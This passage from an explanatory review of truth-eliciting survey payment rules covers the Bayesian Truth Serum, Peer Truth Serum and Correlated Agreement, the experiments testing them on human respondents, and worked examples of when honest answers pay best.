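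Weaver and Prelec defend the short explanation by arguing that respondents need to believe that honesty pays on average, but do not need to know why. Explaining the formula in full could confuse them or encourage them to look for ways to exploit it. Ordinary proper scoring rules offer some support for this view, since forecasters, as Lehmann accepts, rarely calculate their payments under these rules either. But the centre can check their forecasts against the outcome, so the promise that honesty pays is true whatever other people do, at least for forecasters who care only about their average payment.

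The defence justifies leaving out the formula, but not the condition. A centre could tell respondents that honest answers earn the most on average if others are honest too. This is closer to what Prelec proved and needs no mathematics, though it might make respondents wonder whether others will be honest.

Researchers can sometimes check afterwards whether honesty paid as promised. Weaver and Prelec calculated the scores in their first experiment for participants who had been promised rewards for honesty. In one group, participants would have lost by claiming to recognise 21 of the 24 invented items, and in another group, 22. The researchers could check this only because they had invented the items, and a pollster who asks about opinions cannot check answers this way.

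Lehmann argues more broadly that complexity has held back research, because an experiment cannot test the effect of a payment rule that nobody can explain to the participants. Dropping the predictions would not necessarily make the rule easier to explain. In Lehmann's view, mechanisms designed to be detail-free and ask for little input have usually been harder to understand.

Lehmann recommends simpler rules, but these can be confusing too. Choice-matching, which pays people partly for the accuracy of others who gave the same answer, was meant to be more intuitive than the Bayesian Truth Serum. When Zawojska and Krawczyk tried a version of it in a survey about solar panels in Warsaw, participants reported understanding less than those who received no such incentive. Baillon, Peker and van der Zee found the same with peer betting, in which respondents bet on other people's answers. Because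 people respond to a payment rule as they understand it, Lehmann suggests giving them different but equally correct explanations of the same rule and testing whether they behave differently.

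## Do these payments make people more honest?

Unlike ordinary surveys, those that use the Bayesian Truth Serum usually pay respondents according to their scores, tell them that honest answers earn more, and ask them to predict other people's answers. If the answers differ from those in an ordinary survey, any of these could be the cause. Only the payments depend on Prelec's theorem. Researchers could tell respondents that honest answers earn more, or ask for predictions, without calculating a score.

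Experimenters also need to recognise an honest answer, which is hard because the method is designed for questions whose answers nobody can check. Some ask questions whose true answers they know, at least on average. Others ask people what they would do with their money and compare the answers with what people do when the money is real.

### Invented names

A third of the names and terms that Weaver and Prelec showed participants were invented, so anyone who claimed to recognise one was lying or mistaken. In the first experiment, they asked the control group to answer honestly and gave $25 bonuses to a random third of its members instead of the top scorers. Some participants in each group also earned ten cents for every item they claimed to recognise, which gave them a reason to lie. In the second experiment, with 117 students, Weaver and Prelec raised this reward to 25 cents and showed participants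 their payment after each answer.

| Group | Invented items "recognised", first experiment | Invented items "recognised", second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 20% | 24% |
| Control, with a reward for each claim | 42% | 55% |
| Serum | 14% | 13% |
| Serum, with a reward for each claim | 14% | 16% |

The reward more than doubled false claims in the control group but had almost no effect in the serum group. Without the reward, the serum group still claimed to recognise 57% of the real items in the first experiment and 54% in the second, compared with 58% in both control groups, so its members were not simply denying everything. Some of the remaining false claims were probably honest mistakes. In the second experiment, 54% of the serum group claimed to know the grammatical term "interjunction", which closely resembles "interjection".

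The Bayesian Truth Serum scores rewarded honesty only where most people were honest. Weaver and Prelec also applied the formula to the control participants in the first experiment who had earned ten cents for each item they claimed to recognise. In that group, claiming to recognise an invented item scored 0.23 on average and denying it scored 0.08, so a newcomer paid by these scores would have earned more by exaggerating too.

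All participants in both experiments made predictions, so predicting cannot explain why the serum group made fewer false claims. The remaining explanations are the payments and the promise that honest answers earn more money.

### The payments or the promise?

As Lehmann points out, respondents who see no scores can react only to what the centre tells them about the payments. In their third experiment, Weaver and Prelec showed participants payments without explaining them, and also left out the promise. The 27 participants made no predictions, so their payments were based on scores from the second experiment. They claimed to recognise 19% of the invented items, compared with 13% in the earlier serum group and 24% in the earlier control group. But they made fewer false claims as they went on. Over the last 15 items, their rate of false claims was lower than that of either earlier group, although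 only the difference from the control group was statistically significant.

Lehmann counts this, and a similar trend in the second experiment, as evidence about the Bayesian Truth Serum itself. In that experiment, the rate of false claims fell by about 18 percentage points over the course of the survey among participants who had both the serum and the 25-cent reward.

This evidence is encouraging but limited. The third experiment was very small, and Weaver and Prelec compared its participants with groups from an earlier experiment instead of assigning people to groups at random. The participants may also have learned to deny anything unfamiliar, without noticing that honesty earned them more money. They had 60 similar questions and immediate feedback to learn from. Someone who answers a few opinion questions and hears about a bonus days later can't learn this way.

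In *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments* (2017), Frank, Cebrian and colleagues used much larger groups. They asked roughly 3,900 Mechanical Turk workers to toss a coin five times and paid them one cent for each head they reported. Honest reports would average 50% tails. The control group reported 43% and the serum group 47%. If lying explains the whole shortfall, the control group misreported 14% of its tails and the serum group 6%.

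The payment rule probably doesn't explain this improvement. One person's coin toss provides no information about anyone else's, so the signals are not stochastically relevant. If the others are honest and predict 50%, heads and tails both have an information score of ln(0.50 / 0.50) = 0, and a liar still earns the extra cent. If the others predict 50% but report 53% heads, the share in the serum group, heads scores 0.06 and tails −0.06, so the rule would reward lying.

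The workers saw no scores while they reported their tosses. They had read that MIT researchers had developed an algorithm for detecting truth-telling, and this message probably made them more honest. Higher pay was not the reason, because honesty did not improve in an extra control group with the same average pay as the serum group.

In a similar experiment, about 3,000 workers reported dice rolls, and one of the two serum groups also saw the current score next to each possible answer. Both serum groups were more honest than the control group, and seeing the scores made no significant difference to the rolls workers reported. Visible scores had a larger effect when Frank and colleagues let workers choose their payment for a quiz, from ten cents to $1. Workers who saw the scores were more likely than those in the other groups to choose 80 cents. Frank and colleagues consider this an improvement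 in the quality of the information, but people who see the scores before answering can choose the most profitable option, whether or not it is honest.

Lehmann concludes from such trials that the promise reliably makes answers more accurate. Asking respondents to promise to tell the truth seems to work less well. In Weaver and Prelec's fourth experiment, 70 participants earned 15 cents for each item they claimed to recognise. Those who had signed an oath to tell the truth claimed to recognise 52% of the invented items, compared with 21% in the serum group.

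*Paying for the Truth* describes a field experiment in which farmers reported on their neighbours, knowing that their reports would help decide who won cash prizes. Farmers who earned nothing for accuracy lied in favour of their family and friends. Paying for accuracy improved the reports, so payments can overcome a real motive to lie. Witkowski and Parkes's Robust Bayesian Truth Serum did about as well as another payment rule, but this may be because the farmers were responding to the promise of payment for accuracy and not to either formula.

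### Real and hypothetical donations

People often say they would give money to a good cause and then keep it when the choice is real. Economists call this hypothetical bias, and three research teams have tested whether the Bayesian Truth Serum removes it. In each experiment, one group voted on a real donation and another voted on a hypothetical one. A third group also voted on a hypothetical donation, but its members could earn money through the serum for honest answers.

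Weaver and Prelec asked 114 people about giving $4 to the National Endowment for the Arts, a US government agency. In *A penny for your thoughts*, Barrage and Lee (2010) asked students in China about two causes. In *Cheap Talk with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, Lee (2023) asked 380 people about giving $5 to a hospital for children with cancer.

| Experiment | Cause | In favour, real vote | In favour, hypothetical vote | In favour, serum group |
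|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaver and Prelec | Arts agency | 44% | 76% | 47% |
| Barrage and Lee | Tents for disaster relief | 48% | 79% | 77% |
| Barrage and Lee | Hotline for pollution victims | 32% | 83% | 55% |
| Lee | Children's hospital | 30% | 61% | 45% |

On average across Barrage and Lee's two causes, 40% voted for a real donation, 81% for a hypothetical one and 66% under the Bayesian Truth Serum. The serum removed nearly all of the bias in Weaver and Prelec's experiment, about half of it for the hotline and the hospital, and almost none for the tents. Weaver and Prelec's result is less certain than it looks because their groups averaged fewer than 30 people. The true gap between the real vote and the serum vote could easily be 20 percentage points instead of three.

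In that experiment, only the serum groups made predictions, so the payments, the promise and the predictions all changed together. The scores cannot have persuaded anyone to vote against donating, because participants did not know them when they voted, and a vote in favour turned out to pay more, scoring 0.35 compared with −0.10 for a vote against. If the treatment caused the drop in votes for donating from 76% to 47%, it worked through the promise or the act of predicting.

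People can also show hypothetical bias without lying. They may sincerely believe that they would donate, and the Bayesian Truth Serum rewards them for reporting that belief even if it is wrong. In a second experiment, Lee asked people how much they would accept to give up Facebook for a week. The median was $15.61 when some choices were real and $4.94 when all were hypothetical. With the Bayesian Truth Serum it was $5.03, so the payments had practically no effect.

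A warning worked better. When Lee told participants that people answer hypothetical questions differently from real ones, and asked them to imagine that the choice was real, the median rose to $10.64. Lee attributes part of the remaining gap to the inconvenience of deactivating an account and letting a researcher monitor it, which only participants making real choices had to consider.

For the hospital donation, the warning alone reduced support to 48%, about as much as the Bayesian Truth Serum did. The two together reduced it to 29.5%, almost exactly the share in the real vote. Lee argues that the warning makes people aware of a bias they may not have noticed, and the payments give them a reason to correct it.

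### Opinions and sensitive questions

The Bayesian Truth Serum is meant mainly for questions about opinions and personal experiences, where researchers can observe whether answers change but not whether they become more honest. Baillon, Bleichrodt and Granic (2022), in *Incentives in surveys*, addressed this problem by introducing a bias themselves. In a large survey on health and well-being, they preselected an answer for some participants, who could keep or change it. People tend to keep such defaults. The Bayesian Truth Serum reduced this tendency for questions about well-being, apparently because participants made more effort, but not for questions about health. Without a default, it had no effect on either kind of question. Baillon and colleagues judged those answers to be of good quality already, so there may have been little to improve.

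Schoenegger and Verheyen designed their experiment to separate the possible causes. It was a registered report, so reviewers accepted the plan before the researchers collected any data. It repeated an earlier study by Schoenegger, using the same seven philosophical questions on topics such as torture, free choice and the nature of truth. In that study, Schoenegger had found that the Bayesian Truth Serum changed the answers to four of the questions. The researchers divided the new experiment's 706 British participants into four groups.

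| Group | Participants | £1 bonus for the top third | What participants read about the bonus | When they made predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 178 | No | Nothing | After answering all seven questions |
| Extra money | 185 | Yes | It depends on the "quality" of answers | After answering all seven questions |
| Prediction | 173 | No | Nothing | Alongside each question |
| Serum | 170 | Yes | It depends on truthfulness | Alongside each question |

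The control and extra-money groups made their predictions at the end, so that predicting could not influence their answers. Like the serum group, the extra-money group received bonuses for high information scores, but it was not promised that honesty would earn more money.

The serum group's answers did not differ significantly from the control group's on any of the seven questions, though one question had a p-value of 0.007006, just above the threshold of 0.007. The extra-money group did not differ significantly from the control group either. Schoenegger and Verheyen count this as a failure to replicate the earlier study. They designed the experiment to detect effects of a size conventionally called small, and do not rule out smaller ones that might still matter.

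They also report weak evidence that making predictions affects people's answers. The prediction group differed significantly from the control group on one question, the extra-money group on two, and the serum group on one. An effect is plausible because someone who has to estimate how many people strongly disagree with a statement may start to think about why those people disagree. But people tend to assume that others share their views, so predicting would give them little reason to reconsider.

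Chance alone could explain these differences, however. The main statistical test treats one group's answers as an exact standard for the other's, although they come from fewer than 200 people and would vary somewhat from sample to sample. With groups of similar size, this roughly doubles the test statistic. If no treatment had any effect, about 18% of comparisons would pass the threshold, instead of the intended 0.7%. Comparing each pair of groups on each question gives 42 comparisons, so chance would produce seven or eight significant results. Schoenegger and Verheyen found six, and they report in an appendix that they found none with tests that allow for chance variation in both groups.

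The experiment therefore provides almost no evidence that making predictions changes people's answers. The result for the Bayesian Truth Serum is better supported, since even the lenient test found no difference from the control group. But most people have little reason to lie about the nature of truth, so the control group may already have been honest, in which case no payment could have made it more honest.

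In a second registered report, *Does Truth Pay?*, Neville and Williams (2025) chose questions that people had a stronger motive to lie about. They asked 877 people in six English-speaking countries how far they agreed with ten statements about social hierarchy, sexism and old age, such as "Some groups of people are simply inferior to other groups." They expected people who answered honestly to admit to more unpopular views. Everyone made a prediction after each question, and two of the three groups also received the Bayesian Truth Serum's promise and payments.

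Earlier researchers had blamed weak results on distrust, so Neville and Williams paid one of the serum groups its first bonuses halfway through the survey to show that the scoring and the money were real. The early payment made no difference to the average scores, which were 22.9 for that group and 23.1 for the other serum group on a scale from 10 to 50, where higher scores mean more agreement with the unpopular views. It may have confused some participants, since only 76% of the group that received it knew what share of participants would win a bonus, compared with 96% of the other serum group.

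Surprisingly, the control group averaged 25.0. The Bayesian Truth Serum had made people less willing to express unpopular views. Neville and Williams had planned to test only for the opposite effect, so by their own rules the result counts only as a failure to support their hypothesis. However, a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

One possible explanation is that the promise backfired. People who read that an algorithm is judging their truthfulness may feel watched and give the answers they think the researchers want. Another is that Neville and Williams misjudged which answers were embarrassing. Most participants were between 25 and 44, and in that age group it may be acceptable to say that younger people are more productive at work. Participants might then agree with the statement when they answer without thinking, and disagree when they consider it more carefully.

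Greater care could also lower the scores, because random answers would average 30, well above any group's actual average. But carelessness is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since that would require more than a quarter of the control group's answers to be random and none of the serum groups' answers to be. The serum groups also didn't consistently take longer to complete the survey.

Neville and Williams conclude that their results cast serious doubt on the Bayesian Truth Serum as a way to improve psychological surveys. The results do undermine Lehmann's view that the promise reliably improves accuracy, but they do not show that the payment rule failed, because the participants knew neither the formula nor their scores.

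Other surveys are even harder to interpret. John, Loewenstein and Prelec's 2012 survey of questionable research practices used the Bayesian Truth Serum but could not test it, since nobody knows how many psychologists had really engaged in each practice. *Choice-matching for incentive-compatible elicitation of stated preferences* (2026), a field study, tests choice-matching instead. When Zawojska and Krawczyk used choice-matching in their Warsaw survey, people said they would pay more for solar panels than a control group did. Lehmann points out that the survey had no real payments to compare these answers with, so choice-matching may have made people more honest or less honest.

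### What the predictions contribute

None of these experiments measures what a payment rule gains by using predictions. To measure that, researchers would have to give two groups the same questions and the same promise, then pay one group by a rule that uses predictions and the other by a rule that uses only answers. In most of the experiments, every group made predictions, so comparing the groups can't show what the predictions added. Schoenegger and Verheyen varied when respondents made predictions, but this tests whether predicting influences respondents' own answers, not whether predictions lead to better payments.

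The best evidence that the payments themselves make people more honest comes from Weaver and Prelec's third experiment, in which participants made no predictions. Weaver and Prelec calculated the payments using the answers and predictions of an earlier group.

If the promise accounts for most of the increase in honesty, a centre might make it without collecting any predictions, but whether the promise is true would depend on the payment rule. If the centre pays for agreement, it is false to tell a dissatisfied user of the product that honest answers earn more, even when everyone else is honest. Under the Bayesian Truth Serum, the same statement is true if everyone else is honest and Prelec's assumptions hold. Predictions may therefore be worth collecting even if they do not change anyone's answers in a single survey, because they allow the centre to promise rewards for honesty without misleading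 people.

A false promise that honesty pays best could also fail over a long series of questions with visible payments. Dissatisfied users paid for agreement would have many chances to notice that claiming to be satisfied earns more, while those paid by the Bayesian Truth Serum would find that the same lie earns less on average. An experiment like this, using signals that the researchers could check, would show whether asking for predictions helps keep people honest once they have learned how the payments work.

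## Can a tally of earlier answers replace the predictions?

The Bayesian Truth Serum collects predictions because the centre needs a threshold between what dissatisfied and satisfied users expect of others. The common prior, 0.80 in the product example, also lies between these expectations, however much users' experiences change their beliefs. A centre that knows the prior therefore doesn't need to know the posterior predictions, as it would under the peer-prediction method.

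The Peer Truth Serum uses a tally of earlier answers to estimate the prior. The centre publishes R, the share of each answer so far. If a respondent answers x, the payment is

- 1/R(x) − 1 if a randomly chosen peer gives the same answer
- −1 if the peer gives a different answer

Adding one to both payments simplifies the example, because a mismatch then pays nothing. If the tally equals the prior, a match on "satisfied" pays 1/0.80 = 1.25 and a match on "dissatisfied" pays 1/0.20 = 5. A dissatisfied user expects 0.40 × 5 = 2.0 from answering honestly and 0.60 × 1.25 = 0.75 from lying. The table shows how these expected payments change with the tally if the peer is honest.

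| Share of "dissatisfied" in the tally | Satisfied user: truth / lie | Dissatisfied user: truth / lie |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.94 / 1.50 | 4.00 / 0.67 |
| 0.20 | 1.06 / 0.75 | 2.00 / 0.75 |
| 0.50 | 1.70 / 0.30 | 0.80 / 1.20 |

Let r be the tally's share of "dissatisfied" answers. A dissatisfied user is honest if 0.40/r is greater than 0.60/(1 − r), which means r is below 0.40. A satisfied user is honest if 0.85/(1 − r) is greater than 0.15/r, which means r is above 0.15. Both are honest exactly when r is between 0.15 and 0.40, so a rough estimate of the prior is good enough here.

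With the original payments, a user who believes the tally and hasn't tried the product expects to earn zero on average from either answer. If they try the product and report honestly, they expect to earn 0.25. This gain from trying the product is ten times the gain under the peer-prediction table, although the payments are only about three and a half times as spread out.

### Paying for improvements to the tally

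Faltings and colleagues derive the factor 1/R(x) by treating the tally as a forecast of what a randomly chosen user will answer. Under the logarithmic rule, the forecast scores ln R(z) if that user answers z. Suppose a new answer x brings the total to n. Every share shrinks by the factor 1 − 1/n, and the share of x then gains 1/n. If the peer also answers x, the forecast's score rises by

ln( 1 + (1/n) × (1/R(x) − 1) ) ≈ (1/n) × (1/R(x) − 1).

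If the peer gives a different answer, the score falls by about 1/n. Apart from the factor 1/n, these changes in score are the payments of the Peer Truth Serum. For example, if 20 of the first 100 users are dissatisfied, another answer of "dissatisfied" raises that share from 20% to 20.8%. The forecast's score rises by 0.039 if the peer is dissatisfied and falls by 0.010 if not.

The centre therefore pays for answers that make the tally a better forecast. Faltings points out that if payments are proportional to these improvements, the total improvement in the tally limits the total payment, so the centre can cap its budget in advance. But the improvements shrink as the tally grows, so late respondents may earn too little to compensate them for their effort.

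With the quadratic rule, the same derivation gives a payment of 2 − 2R(x) for a match and −2R(x) for a mismatch. This version favours the answer whose probability has risen most in absolute terms, while the logarithmic version favours the one with the largest proportional rise. With two answers, both versions favour the same one, but with three or more they may favour different ones.

### The self-predicting condition

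When R equals the prior, a user with signal s who answers x expects P(x | s)/P(x), ignoring the constant. Honesty is therefore the best choice if

P(s | s)/P(s) > P(x | s)/P(x) for every other answer x.

This is the self-predicting condition from earlier, written as a formula. A dissatisfied user meets it because 0.40/0.20 = 2.0 exceeds 0.60/0.80 = 0.75.

With two possible answers, the condition holds whenever having an experience makes people think others are more likely to have had it too, because they must then consider the other answer less likely. With more than two answers, it also holds if people learn by counting, as with the Dirichlet prior used earlier, because only the answer they observed becomes more likely.

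The condition can fail when one answer is also evidence for another. In the earlier example with delighted, satisfied and disappointed users, the prior probabilities are 0.05, 0.40 and 0.55. A satisfied user thinks the product is more likely to be good, which raises the probability of a satisfied peer to 0.425 and that of a delighted peer to 0.0625. The probability of a delighted peer rises more in proportion, so the user expects 1.25 from claiming to be delighted and 1.06 from telling the truth. The quadratic version would keep this user honest, but a delighted user would then lie, because being delighted raises the probability of a satisfied peer by 0.10 and that of a delighted peer by 0.05.

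Grades may cause the same problem, since a grader who gives an essay 7 out of 10 may also expect more 8s. Shnayder and Parkes (2016), in *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment*, simulated several payment rules on three million peer assessments from the online course platform edX. Burrell and Schoenebeck (2022), in *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*, say that work shows that real peer assessments probably violate the self-predicting condition, especially when there are many possible grades. Faltings also accepts that the condition often fails for particular observations, even where it holds on average.

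Even when the condition holds, it guarantees only that honesty pays the most on average. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) shows that some respondents who care about more than the average will prefer to lie. In the product example, a user who always says "dissatisfied" has a 20% chance of the top payment of 5, compared with 8% for an honest user. The honest user earns more on average, 1.25 compared with 1.00, but a user competing for a highest-score prize might lie.

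### When the tally is wrong

Early on, the tally may be far from what users believe. Faltings and colleagues prove that honesty is still an equilibrium if every share in the tally is within a certain percentage of the prior. That percentage depends on the margin by which each signal satisfies the self-predicting condition. In the product example it is 17%, so the share of "dissatisfied" can be between 0.166 and 0.234. The exact range is wider, from 0.15 to 0.40, because the general result allows for every share being wrong in the least favourable direction.

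Outside the range, the helpful reporting described earlier, in which users lie only by giving answers they think the tally under-represents, can still correct the tally. The proof assumes that users are "informed", meaning that for each answer, their prior and the true share lie on the same side of the tally. If an answer's share in the tally is too large, informed users believe so too, so nobody gives that answer falsely and its share falls towards the true one. Because the shares sum to one, correcting every share that is too large also corrects those that are too small.

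The assumption matters in the product example. Suppose the tally starts at 50% satisfied, the product is bad and new users still believe that 80% of people will be satisfied. They are not informed, because the true share, 40%, is below the tally and their belief is above it. Everyone says "satisfied" until the tally passes 60%. Honest answers then pull it back down, and it stays near 60%. If the product is good, the tally stays near 85% instead of reaching 90%, because satisfied users start to gain by claiming to be dissatisfied.

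Users therefore have to learn from the tally, but learning weakens the incentive. Someone who has become 99% sure that the product is good predicts 0.898 after a good experience and 0.871 after a bad one, so the tally has to lie between these two values, a much narrower range than before. If the tally matches the prior, a satisfied user gains 0.03 by being honest, down from 0.31.

Paying for the early lies can also waste money, because nobody needs to try the product while everyone is saying "satisfied". With more than two possible answers, respondents may also have to guess which lie the others will choose. In an example by Faltings and colleagues, a respondent whose peer is honest expects a reward of 1.2 for either of two false answers and 0.6 for the truth.

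Faltings and colleagues also show that these limits are hard to avoid. Apart from rescaling, the Peer Truth Serum is the only rule of its kind that meets three requirements:

- It gives uninformed respondents no reason to prefer one answer.
- It makes honesty an equilibrium when the tally is close to the prior.
- It leads the tally to the truth when respondents are informed.

No such rule can guarantee convergence if respondents are not informed or if signals may change beliefs in any way. If respondents have different priors, the guarantee still holds for questions with two possible answers, but not for questions with more.

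### Taking the tally from other questions

The crowdsourcing version of the Peer Truth Serum avoids starting with a poor tally by using answers to similar questions from the same round. The centre keeps this tally hidden until everyone has answered. Radanovic calls this version the robust peer truth serum and describes how it scores a user of one product. The centre randomly selects one user of each of M similar products, including a peer who tried the same product. It then calculates r, the share of these M users who gave the same answer as the user being scored. If r is zero, the payment is zero. Otherwise, the payment is 1/r − 1 if the peer gave that answer and −1 if not.

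If the others are honest, a user with signal s who answers x expects

( P(x | s)/P(x) − 1 ) × ( 1 − (1 − P(x))^(M−1) ).

The first factor is the proportional rise in the answer's probability, and the second is the chance that at least one of the M − 1 users of other products gave the same answer. With ten products, a dissatisfied user expects 0.87 from honesty and −0.25 from lying, while a satisfied user expects 0.06 and −0.22. With only two products, the incentive is weaker but still favours honesty, with figures of 0.20 and −0.20 for a dissatisfied user and 0.05 and −0.05 for a satisfied one.

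Longer lists of answers require more questions, because rare answers are often missing from a small sample and then pay nothing. Radanovic's guarantee depends on how much a signal raises the probability of other answers compared with its own. If the rarest answer has a prior probability of 5%, ten questions are enough when the proportional rise for any other answer is at most 19% of the rise for the true one. The limit is 55% with 30 questions, 84% with 60, and 96% with 100. Within these limits, honesty is also the highest-paying equilibrium. But no number of questions is enough in the example with delighted users, where the rise for the false answer is four times that for the true one.

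Respondents no longer need to share a prior, because someone who cannot see the tally expects it to match their own beliefs about similar products. In the earlier example, a user who was initially 80% sure that a product was good did better to lie under the Robust Bayesian Truth Serum when everyone else was 95% sure. Under the crowdsourcing version, the same user expects a tally of 80% "satisfied" and does best to answer honestly. Hiding the tally also makes it harder for respondents to coordinate on whichever answer is rarest.

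To use a tally instead of predictions, the centre needs questions that respondents consider similar before they answer. Suppose a travel site combines luxury hotels, which satisfy 95% of their guests, with hostels, which satisfy 65%. The combined tally might be 80%. A disappointed luxury guest who still expects more than 80% of the other guests to be satisfied does better by claiming to be satisfied too. A pollster asking a single question about a unique event has no similar questions to combine into a tally.

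### Trials with workers, students and walkers

Some of the evidence comes from tasks with known answers. Crowd workers who have just done ten tasks with the answer 100 tend to overestimate when the next answer is 50. Faltings and colleagues report that a bonus for uncommon answers, derived from the Peer Truth Serum, eliminated this bias on Mechanical Turk. On their polling site, Swissnoise, they also randomly assigned users to a prediction market or to the Peer Truth Serum. The two methods predicted events about equally well, although payments under the Peer Truth Serum did not depend on the outcomes.

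Radanovic, Faltings and Jurca tested the crowdsourcing version in a course on artificial intelligence at EPFL, a Swiss university. Students graded each other's answers to three quizzes, using the correct solutions, and earned bonus points towards their own grades. The researchers divided the students into three groups, which rotated through three rules for awarding the points: a fixed bonus, output agreement and the crowdsourcing version. They then compared the grades the students gave with those the teaching assistants gave.

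The first two quizzes, in which each student graded four partial solutions, showed no significant differences. For the third quiz, the researchers had each student grade ten.

| Payment rule, third quiz | Students | Incorrect grades |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdsourcing version of the Peer Truth Serum | 16 | 6.88% |
| Output agreement | 16 | 10.48% |
| Fixed bonus | 14 | 11.98% |

The p-values were 0.0255 for the comparison with output agreement and 0.0497 for the comparison with the fixed bonus. Both are above 0.017, the threshold corrected for three comparisons, and counting the two earlier quizzes would lower that threshold further. Each rule also applied to only one small group per quiz, so the best group may have contained better graders. Burrell and Schoenebeck add that they cannot tell from the trial whether students graded more honestly or just more carefully.

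The payments may also be too noisy to measure how accurately each student grades. Burrell and Schoenebeck simulated classes of 500 students who honestly graded four submissions per assignment on a scale from 0 to 10. The Peer Truth Serum's payments were a poor guide to who had graded accurately. Penalising students for their distance from the average grade worked much better, although it gave them more reason to grade strategically. The EPFL students had an easier task, choosing from three or four options for each part of a solution.

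A larger trial tested the Personalized Peer Truth Serum, a variant for personal data. People who measure their own bodies have no peer observing the same thing, so the centre groups them by their other measurements. It scores each reported value by the logarithm of how common it is in the person's group compared with how common it is among all participants. In *Incentive Mechanism Design for Responsible Data Governance*, Timko, Niederstadt and colleagues (2023) asked 691 people in Germany to record a walk or run of 15 to 20 minutes with a phone app and report seven figures, such as distance and energy burned. Everyone could win one of several €50 prizes. The chance of winning depended on scores for 501 participants and was fixed for the other 190, of whom 100 had to submit a screenshot as proof.

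The researchers measured how far each group's average figures were from those of the screenshot group, in standard deviations. After they removed extreme values, such as one person's claim to have burned 283,500 calories, the distance was 0.118 for the group with score-based chances and 0.192 for the group with fixed chances (p = 0.054). In the full sample, the score-based group was further away, at 4.80 compared with 3.96, but the difference was far from significant. Removing extreme reports excludes some of the dishonesty and carelessness that the payments were supposed to prevent. These reports were about as common with score-based chances (20% of participants) as with fixed ones (22%).

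The comparison has other weaknesses. Timko and colleagues planned for 500 people in each group but had to recruit the groups one after another, so the score-based group walked mostly in winter and the fixed-chance group mostly in spring. Comparing averages also hides errors that cancel out and counts real differences between walks as errors.

The trial is more informative about whether people accept such payments. Participants had to pass a comprehension check on the basic features of the scoring. In the score-based group, 81% felt the researchers had explained the method properly, about five percentage points fewer than in the other groups, and 70% expected a fair score.

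## Can answers to many similar questions replace the predictions?

The crowdsourcing version of the Peer Truth Serum estimates how common each answer is from the answers to other questions. Answers to several questions can also show how closely two people's answers are related. If users of the same product agree more often than users of different products, their answers must contain information about the products. The centre can measure this difference without asking anyone for a prediction.

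In the running example, suppose the centre asks about many products, each of which is good with probability 0.8. Two honest users of the same product give each pair of answers with these probabilities:

| | Peer satisfied | Peer dissatisfied |
|---|---|---|
| **User satisfied** | 0.68 | 0.12 |
| **User dissatisfied** | 0.12 | 0.08 |

They agree with probability 0.68 + 0.08 = 0.76. Honest users of two different products agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. (It is a coincidence that 0.68 is also the probability that two users of the same product are both satisfied.)

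### Subtracting the agreement due to chance

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, proposed paying for the difference between these two probabilities. Suppose a user and a peer have tried the same kettle, the user has also tried a toaster, and the peer has also tried a lamp. The user receives a dollar if their answers about the kettle match, and loses a dollar if the user's answer about the toaster matches the peer's answer about the lamp.

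If both are honest, the user expects to earn $0.76 − $0.68 = $0.08. A user who always says "satisfied" matches an honest peer with probability 0.80 on the kettle and 0.80 across the other two products, so they expect to earn nothing. If everyone says "satisfied", each user gains and loses a dollar every time, which nets to zero. Random answers also earn zero on average.

Dasgupta and Ghosh designed the rule for crowd workers, who can guess instead of looking carefully. They prove that if every worker who makes an effort is right more than half the time, making an effort and reporting honestly is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium pays more. If trying a product costs a user the equivalent of 0.50, the centre has to multiply the payments by more than 6.25 to cover the effort, compared with more than 20 under the peer-prediction table. But the reward depends on how uncertain the quality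 is. If 99% of products were good, an honest user would expect to earn only 0.005.

Single payments are also noisy. In the example, an honest user gains a dollar 24% of the time, loses one 16% of the time and otherwise gets nothing.

Kong and Schoenebeck showed that the expected payment is a form of mutual information, so the data-processing argument used for the Bayesian Truth Serum also applies here. The centre needs to know that users of the same product tend to agree, but it doesn't need to know the prior.

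### Counting related answers as matches

This rule can fail when a question has more than two possible answers, as in the earlier example with delighted, satisfied and disappointed users. For each pair of answers, the table shows the probability that two users of the same product give that pair, minus the probability that two users of different products do.

| | Peer delighted | Peer satisfied | Peer disappointed |
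|---|---|---|---|
| **User delighted** | +0.0025 | +0.0050 | −0.0075 |
| **User satisfied** | +0.0050 | +0.0100 | −0.0150 |
| **User disappointed** | −0.0075 | −0.0150 | +0.0225 |

If only exact matches count, honest users earn the sum of the diagonal, 0.035, on average. If the peer is honest, a user can raise this average to 0.0375 by claiming to be satisfied when delighted. If both users do this, they earn 0.045 each.

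Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, solve this problem with the Correlated Agreement mechanism. It counts two answers as a match whenever their entry in the table is positive. Write S(x, y) = 1 for such a pair and 0 for any other. If the user answers x about the kettle and v about the toaster, and the peer answers y about the kettle and w about the lamp, the payment is

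S(x, y) − S(v, w).

The expected payment for any way of answering is the sum of the table's entries, each multiplied by the probability that the resulting answers count as a match. Honesty multiplies every positive entry by one and every negative entry by zero, so no other way of answering can earn more than honesty does, which is 0.045 in the example. A user who ignores their experience gives every entry in a column the same multiplier, and because each column sums to zero, their expected payment is zero. Shnayder and colleagues call a rule "informed truthful" if no way of answering pays more than honesty, and ignoring one's signal always pays less.

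However, "delighted" and "satisfied" have the same pattern of signs, so a delighted user earns as much by claiming to be satisfied. The mechanism gives users a reason to try the product, but not to distinguish between these two answers. Shnayder and colleagues prove that no rule of this form can do better if the centre knows only the signs.

The problem was common in a set of 325,523 real peer assessments of answers to 104 questions from 17 online courses. Exact matching works when each grade makes all the others less likely. This held for only about a third of the questions with three possible grades, and for none with four or five. For about half of the questions, at least two grades had the same pattern of signs, so Correlated Agreement could not separate them.

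The centre needs to know which pairs of answers are positively correlated. If it doesn't, it can split the questions into two halves, estimate the signs of the correlations in each half, and use them to score the other half. Honesty is then only approximately the best choice. The number of questions that guarantees a given accuracy grows with the cube of the number of possible answers, so going from two answers to four requires eight times as many questions. Halving the permitted error requires four times as many.

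Respondents may not need to understand Correlated Agreement to answer honestly under it. Faltings cites a 2022 proof that respondents who adjust their behaviour by certain standard learning methods come to answer honestly under this mechanism.

### Deciding how to answer before or after the experience

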